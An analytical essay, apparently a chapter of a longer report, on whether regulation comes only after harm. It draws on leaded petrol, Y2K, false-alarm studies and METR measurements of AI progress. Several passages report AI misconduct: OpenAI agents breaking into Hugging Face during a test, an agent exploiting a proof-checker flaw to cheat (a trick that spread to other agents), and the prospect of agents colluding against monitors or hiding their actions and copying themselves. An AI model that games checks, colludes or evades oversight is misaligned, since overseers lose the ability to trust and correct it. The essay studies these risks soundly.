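The surgeon general called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The head of the company that sold the lead additive called it an "apparent gift of God". Sales stopped while a committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. After seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might be harmful and said the research must continue. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for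 the next forty years industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

Several doctors at the conference said that companies should have to show that leaded petrol was safe, but in practice scientists had to show that it was dangerous. In 1938 Congress required sellers to show that new medicines were safe, but it didn't do the same for petrol. The workers' deaths didn't settle whether leaded petrol endangered the public, because the companies could say that drivers and pedestrians faced much lower doses.

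Industry research then made the harm harder to recognise. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who led it, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural in people and could not do much harm. But the second group was probably exposed too, so the comparison could not reveal the damage. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead, challenged this reasoning. He and his colleagues showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

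The catalytic converter did more than the health evidence to turn American regulators against leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cleaner exhaust, and GM decided to meet the standard with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. GM had sold its stake in the lead additive business in 1962, so it could accept unleaded petrol at little cost. Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still wanted a separate rule to protect health, in case somebody invented a converter that tolerated lead. The EPA issued one in December 1973. The makers of the additive sued, and a court struck the rule down, but an appeal court restored it in 1976, reasoning that the law was meant to prevent harm.

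The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1995. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

Europe's experience was more varied. West Germany cut the lead in petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, on scientific advice and without much public pressure. In Britain, a well-funded campaign made lead a political issue. A royal commission published a call for lead-free petrol in April 1983, and the government, with an election approaching, accepted it within half an hour. Britain still needed other countries to agree, because European rules did not yet allow a member state to require lead-free petrol. The West Germans supported the change mainly because they wanted catalytic converters to protect their forests.

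Poorer countries waited much longer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, when 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for road vehicles, in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign, and its estimate depends on a model of what would otherwise have happened, so the fall in children's blood lead is firmer evidence of the benefit.

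The American rule came 51 years after Clark's warning, and the last sale came 99 years after it. For at least the last 25 of those years, the world had both the evidence and a working substitute.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A collection of ignored warnings would be misleading if governments often regulated dangers that turned out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such mistakes in another chapter of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. Most came from a few books and articles critical of regulation.

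Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two criteria. The authorities had to have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national ones. Their table gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
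|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Damage to the ozone layer was one of the 28 real risks. Critics were still calling it a false alarm two decades after Molina and Rowland's warning.

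The swine flu case shows that responding to a false alarm can do harm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme and later paid $83 million in compensation.

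One of its advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Other officials objected that distributing it would then take too long. Covid-19 showed that this concern was serious, but storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm in 1976. A government that isn't sure whether to act can often prepare first.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but this doesn't follow from their data. They compared a list of complaints about regulation with cases that the European Environment Agency had chosen because regulation came late. Neither is a fair sample of what governments do. Hansen was also on the editorial team of the 2013 report, according to the agency's acknowledgements.

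The criteria also make false alarms hard to find. A third of the cases count as unsettled, and some of those alarms may yet prove false. Even a real risk can lead to a rule that does more harm than good, as Peltzman argued about the 1962 drug amendments, but such a rule would not count as a false alarm. Other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Of the 32 cases the review classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms. Four is too many to ignore, but critics had compiled these cases to show that regulators overreact, so the review still makes a good case against using a list of supposed scares to dismiss a new warning.

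### The Year 2000 problem

The European Environment Agency mentioned the Year 2000 computer problem as a possible false alarm but did not study it. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out by the 1970s. In the 1990s companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, on checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

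One explanation is that the repairs worked, and another is that there had never been much danger. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems. This is good evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it isn't conclusive, because many of those countries depended less on computers and some used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

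The danger was real for some systems, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch the program fail. The repairs also missed some faults. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. So the repairs prevented some harm, but nobody can say how much. Because little went wrong at the new year, the people who had paid for the repairs looked foolish.

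Tests before the event can therefore show that the danger existed, which a quiet outcome can't do. A company that stops a dangerous AI model before release could similarly publish what the model did in tests. That would be less convincing than the test with the clock set forward, because models don't always behave in tests as they do in use.

It was also unusually easy to organise a response to the Year 2000 problem. Everybody knew the deadline, and it couldn't move. Each company's repairs mostly protected its own business, so it had no reason to fight them the way lead producers fought the EPA.

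### What goes with a short lag

Six conditions recur in the faster responses: visible victims, a clear cause, an already drafted remedy, an agency with power to act, few firms to control, and a cheap substitute. Most of them were present when the United States passed its 1938 drug law. Before 1833, by contrast, no inspectorate protected children who worked in mills, and mill owners had no equally cheap replacement for their labour.

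None of these conditions is essential. Biologists paused their experiments although nobody had been harmed, and the SEC approved trading halts while people were still arguing about the cause of the crash. Having several of the conditions doesn't guarantee a quick response either. The response to leaded petrol was slow, although newspapers had reported workers' deaths, there were only a few producers, and a substitute existed. Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis in 1921 on petrol containing 30% alcohol and had praised the blend. Ten cases are too few to calculate how much each of the six conditions matters.

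The cost of changing, and who has to pay it, probably matters most. Lead came out of petrol once GM needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, and similar interests help explain why DuPont accepted limits on CFCs and why the 1833 factory law passed. In each case a powerful group either gained from the rule or lost nothing by it. Having few firms to regulate helps mainly when those firms are willing to change. If they aren't, and they are rich, they can easily organise against a rule and pay for most of the research, as the lead industry did.

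AI meets some of the conditions, but this depends a good deal on the harm:

| Condition | Where AI has it | Where AI lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Fake nude images | Beginners whom nobody hired |
| Clear cause | The break-in, which OpenAI traced to its own agents | The fall in junior hiring, which remote work may partly explain |
| Drafted remedy | Bills on audits and incident reports | A proven way to keep agents under control |
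| Agency with power | The European Commission, since August 2026 | The United States, for the safety of advanced models |
| Few firms | Training the most capable models | Running open-weight models, which anyone can copy |
| Cheap substitute | Apps that undress people, which few would miss | General-purpose models |

Fake nude images met nearly all the conditions, and legislators still took more than three years. That is a discouraging sign for harder problems.

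The lack of a remedy is probably the most serious gap. Congress could require safety tests for drugs in 1938 because useful tests already existed. A law requiring tests of AI models can only be as good as the tests, which are still unreliable. So having a bill ready may save less time with AI than it did with drugs.

Leaded petrol also shows the danger of leaving research to the companies being regulated. AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, and outside reviewers depend on the companies for access to it.

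### Never, or usually?

The American ban on CFC spray cans is enough to refute the claim that protection never comes before harm. The pause on recombinant DNA and the ban on scrapie-infected meat are further examples of early action.

Organisations spent enormous sums on Year 2000 repairs before the date arrived, so even the more cautious claim that people never accept expensive protection before they have been hurt doesn't hold. The ban on spray cans fits that claim because it was cheap. But the Year 2000 repairs did not require imposing costs on an unwilling industry for the benefit of other people. Protection that does require this is much harder to find in advance of harm, and many proposals for AI would require it.

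The claim that protection usually comes only after harm is probably true of the first rule against a new kind of danger. It fits most of the cases here that have an effective rule, and the long delays over asbestos and lead make it more believable. But all these histories come from collections weighted towards failures, so they can't show how often the claim is true.

The claim that protection comes only after harm is a poor description of protection as a whole, because a rule adopted after one disaster can prevent later ones. The 1938 drug law, for example, kept thalidomide off the American market. Anyone who counted only the origins of laws would record that law as a late response and miss the harm it prevented.

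## Whether faster machines would leave no time for defence

Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after scientists had shown that it was poisonous. The delay did terrible harm, but the poison spread slowly enough that the world still had time to get rid of it. Those who say protection will come too late predict that people won't have that much time with AI. Past cases can't prove or disprove this forecast, but people can already check some of its premises.

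### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people can probably understand, sooner or later, any machine they build. But they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to finish its task, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared them to a driver who reacts too slowly to brake before the car hits a wall.

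His example of a machine surpassing its maker was a checkers program that learned from earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat its programmer, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

Wiener also argued that an off switch may not help, because the person in charge of a fast machine may not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, which can be as disabling as paralysis. The patient's muscles are healthy, but he can't stand up because he gets no information from them about the position of his body. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem in 2012, when they could have cut off the faulty orders but didn't know where they came from.

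He advised people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine if they can't interfere once it has started. He also described a case in which nobody could learn from experience. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from real nuclear wars would need so many that humanity would probably be gone before the machine had learned enough.

Wiener shows how control can fail, but not that it must. The factory owner could have set a limit on unsold bottles beforehand, as the Chicago exchange had done with price jumps before the flash crash. Wiener's argument is also about machines that *act* faster than people can follow. The claim that protection comes only after harm usually combines this with a separate problem, machines that *improve* faster than governments can legislate.

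### Five premises

To conclude that there would be no time for defence, one has to believe five things about some particular danger:

1. The harm becomes enormous before people recognise it.
2. Nobody can undo it.
3. Nobody has installed a working safeguard beforehand.
4. Defence doesn't speed up along with the machines.
5. Nobody can slow development enough for defence to catch up.

Each premise closes off one way of escaping the danger. If even one of them is false, there may still be time.

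The speed of AI doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, though people often argue as if it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why, using a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but control may still be adequate if the safeguards started with a large margin. Control may also be inadequate while the gap stays constant, if the margin was already too small. Capability and control have no agreed unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other.

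### How far AI moves during a delay

One aspect of AI capability, the length of task a model can complete, can be measured in units of time. METR, the organisation that helped to review OpenAI's systems after the break-in at Hugging Face, uses a measure called the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The curve usually falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. Task length here means the time a person would need, and the model is typically several times faster.

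In that first paper, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress may have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, as *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's newer estimates, recalls. Four months is the middle of that range. The formula from the Covid-19 epidemic then gives the progress that AI makes during a delay. The table applies it to some of the response lags in the historical cases, with both doubling times:

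| Response | Lag | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts after the flash crash | 5 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Hugging Face break-in, so far | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| American drug law, from the elixir deaths | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| EU ban on apps that make fake nude images | 39 months | 860 times | 48 times |
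| American drug law, from the first bill | 5 years | 33,000 times | 380 times |

A response that takes five months arrives while AI systems are still much like the ones that prompted it, but a law that takes 39 months may apply to very different ones. If the best model could do a 16-hour task at the start, a task 860 times as long would take almost seven years of full-time work, and one 48 times as long would take about four and a half months. The choice between the two doubling times makes little difference for quick responses but leads to completely different forecasts for slow ones. The bottom rows are too uncertain to take literally because they assume that a trend continues unchanged for years.

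The forum post itself predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They can do that easily while reinforcement learning is a small part of their budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

Growth could also speed up. Suppose that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months, so the time horizon would become infinite one month after the 39-month law was ready. This is impossible, and something would slow the growth long before then. METR compared the possible curves in 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than this kind of runaway growth.

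### Capability is not harm

During the Covid-19 epidemic, the harm itself was doubling, since four times as many infections meant roughly four times as many deaths. An AI model that can do tasks 860 times as long does not do 860 times as much damage, because the damage also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and how well other people have protected themselves.

METR's tasks are also very different from most real work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and that a computer can check the answers. Models do worse when the task is messy or a person judges the whole result. Time horizons in other fields can differ widely from these. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models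 process images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The measure is still relevant despite these limits. METR's tests include breaking into computers, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a 50% success rate. Harm could also grow more abruptly than capability. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps of an attack may get nothing, while a slightly better one gets control of the network. The arithmetic could therefore understate the danger as easily as overstate it.

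METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. It is also uncertain how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

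With a four-month doubling time, an error of 30% is equivalent to only about two months of progress. An error in the doubling time would matter far more. If the readings are too high mainly for the newest models, as METR suspects, they also make growth look faster than it is.

### Is progress speeding up?

Since METR can't measure the longest horizons well, the best recent evidence about pace comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic.

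METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

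If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double every two months instead of every four, and would be nearly six times as long by the end of a five-month response. METR can't test this with its current tasks.

The interval also understates how uncertain the estimate is. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A person who works faster at some tasks doesn't speed up the whole company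 by the same amount.

According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but commercial sensitivity would be a reason for secrecy even if the details couldn't help others go faster.

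METR's findings also matter for recognition lag, because the fastest progress was in models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. METR, which also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

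### Would people notice, and could they repair the damage?

People have recognised most AI incidents quickly, including the July break-in and the scandal over Grok's pictures. But Anthropic took five months to report the first visa application that one of its models submitted. The weakness in OpenAI's monitoring is another reason to doubt that the next incident will be as easy to notice.

The simulated collapse of ozone over the tropics suggests that a danger can build up for decades with little warning. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale, so nobody knows whether danger from AI would build up the same way.

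Some harm from AI is permanent. Nobody can recall published model weights or make classmates forget a picture. The claim that defence would come too late is about harm that is both permanent and enormous, which is much harder to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain both why nobody could stop the process and why no group of people would survive and recover. Evidence that AI can cause a severe disaster supports only the first part of such a prediction.

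The third outcome could begin without a disaster. People could hand one decision after another to AI because each step seemed convenient, and later find that they could no longer take the decisions back. They couldn't count on a warning shot. But delegation alone doesn't prove that this is happening, because people who can still replace and overrule a system have kept their influence.

### A century in a decade

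In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make a strong case for worrying about speed, arguing that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Once AI systems can do research, the size of the research workforce no longer depends on how many people universities can train. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough estimate that the number of AI systems developers can run might grow about 25-fold a year.

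MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 arriving within ten years. The time between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb would shrink from six and a half years to about eight months. Governments would not think or negotiate ten times faster. If they took thirteen years to go from warning to treaty, as they did with the ozone layer, they would have to cope with 130 years' worth of new technology in the meantime.

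Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. The last step, diffusion, depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their buildings and ways of working, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades to transform the economy, which would give society time to adapt.

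The slow adoption of AI by American firms supports the view that there would be time for defence. Physical experiments also take time, as the trials of the Covid-19 vaccines did. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI developer Google DeepMind, think that the speed of chemical reactions and the difficulty of simulating living things could limit what faster thinking achieves.

But slow diffusion protects people only from harm that spreads through ordinary use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. A criminal can try a new model without the redesign a factory might need before using it. AI developers also adopt their own tools quickly. Anthropic says its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it admits this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

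Slow diffusion can even make such dangers worse, because defenders, unlike attackers, need ordinary organisations to change, for example by installing security fixes faster. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of the economy but much less right about computer security. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of technological progress in a decade remains a forecast. METR found that progress roughly doubled at one company, which is a step in that direction, but the finding concerns software tasks and is far from a tenfold acceleration of technology as a whole.

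### Could defence speed up too?

AI has already sped up defence in some places. Mozilla and OpenAI have used it to find flaws in their own systems, and companies also use it to monitor their AI agents.

Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both the promise and the weakness of such monitoring. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They failed to stop the cheating because they could not punish the cheats or reach a person. The researchers thought the right procedures could have contained it. But agents that watch one another might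 also collude or talk one another out of objecting.

Governments can use AI too, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to adopt tools that help officials reason and make decisions. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to draft and revise laws, which it expected to make legislating 70% faster. If the European Union could do the same, its 39-month process would take about 12 months, and AI would advance about eight-fold in that time instead of 860-fold.

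A democracy would probably gain much less, because writing the law is seldom the slow part. The FRONTIER Act and the American drug bill of 1933 both stalled in Congress after they had been drafted. AI could shorten recognition lag by finding incidents earlier. It could also shorten implementation lag, for example by helping to write the technical standards that delayed the EU's rules on high-risk systems. But most of the delay in the historical cases was decision lag, which came from disagreement about who should bear the cost, and drafting bills faster doesn't settle that disagreement.

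### Could people slow development?

The delay formula depends only on the ratio of the response lag to the doubling time, so slowing AI helps exactly as much as speeding up government. If horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow 29-fold instead of 860-fold during the 39 months it takes to pass a law. Passing the law in half the time would have the same effect.

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 showed that researchers can hold back a technology because of harm they predict. The first prominent attempt to do this with AI failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk and many AI researchers signed it, but the leading developers carried on.

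By September 2026 the head of a leading developer was asking for something similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside each company;
- coordination between companies on the pace of progress;
- cooperation between governments.

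Anthropic committed only to the first, understandably, since the other two need partners, but evaluators alone don't slow anything. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

METR's report is an early test of the call, and it isn't encouraging. When its researchers left Anthropic, about seven weeks after the essay appeared, they had seen no evidence of significant obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months, though they were not confident about this. Seven weeks is too short to say the call has failed, but Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it another reason not to fall behind.

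The objections to a slowdown are serious. Genewein and colleagues mention that it could delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity. The American drug lag shows that such delays can do real harm and that the people harmed seldom know it. A country that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, and developers may move to places with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that, in the long run, competition may favour whoever adopts powerful technology, whether or not it makes people better off.

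A slowdown is also technically difficult. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation effectively available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying three factors:

- cheaper hardware, about 1.5 times a year;
- higher spending, about 2.5 times;
- more efficient algorithms, about 3 times.

If companies agreed to stop raising their spending, the other two factors would still multiply to 4.5 times a year. To do much more, an agreement would have to cover research on algorithms. Anthropic's reason for censoring METR's report shows how hard that research would be for outsiders to inspect, whereas data centres are much easier to count.

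A supporter of a slowdown can accept much of this. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) concedes that slowing innovation will be hard, practically and politically, but calls it the right decision. A slowdown could also be temporary. People die when a medicine is delayed by a year, and people might also die if there is a year less to find a way of keeping agents under control. Nobody has a good estimate of either death toll, so comparing them can't settle the disagreement.

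People could also be forced to slow down. Genewein and colleagues think that a large accident, or even a credible near miss, could make further development politically impossible by turning voters and regulators against it. This is plausible, since nuclear power met much stronger opposition after Three Mile Island. But the slowdown would come only after something had gone wrong. It would work only if people survived and understood the first large accident, and the too-late claim is that they would not.

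Developers have already paused for short periods. OpenAI's longer pause in 2026 lasted two weeks. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 8% in that time. Two weeks is long enough for particular repairs but far too short for a legislature to catch up.

### Which premises hold?

| Premise | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes enormous before people recognise it | Untested | AI incidents so far have been small, and people noticed most of them quickly |
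| Nobody can undo it | Supported for some harms, untested for catastrophes | Published weights and private pictures can't be recalled, but no AI disaster has tested recovery |
| Nobody has installed a working safeguard beforehand | Disputed | Exchanges had automatic limits, but OpenAI's test environments failed twice |
| Defence doesn't speed up | False for finding flaws, largely true for installing fixes and passing laws | Software makers use AI to find flaws, but people still have to install the fixes and agree on rules |
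| Nobody can slow development | Disputed | Companies have paused briefly, but no slowdown across the industry has happened |

For many dangers, at least one of the premises is clearly false. When a browser has a flaw, for example, its maker can quickly fix it for everyone. The conclusion is much harder to dismiss for an agent that can hide its actions and copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. No such agent has yet done great damage, and nobody has shown that people could stop one in time.

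The first two premises depend mostly on what the danger is like, while the other three depend on what people do before it arrives. Someone who says it will be too late is therefore partly predicting that companies and governments won't prepare. Companies and governments could still prove that prediction wrong by testing safeguards now, or by agreeing in advance on what would make them stop.
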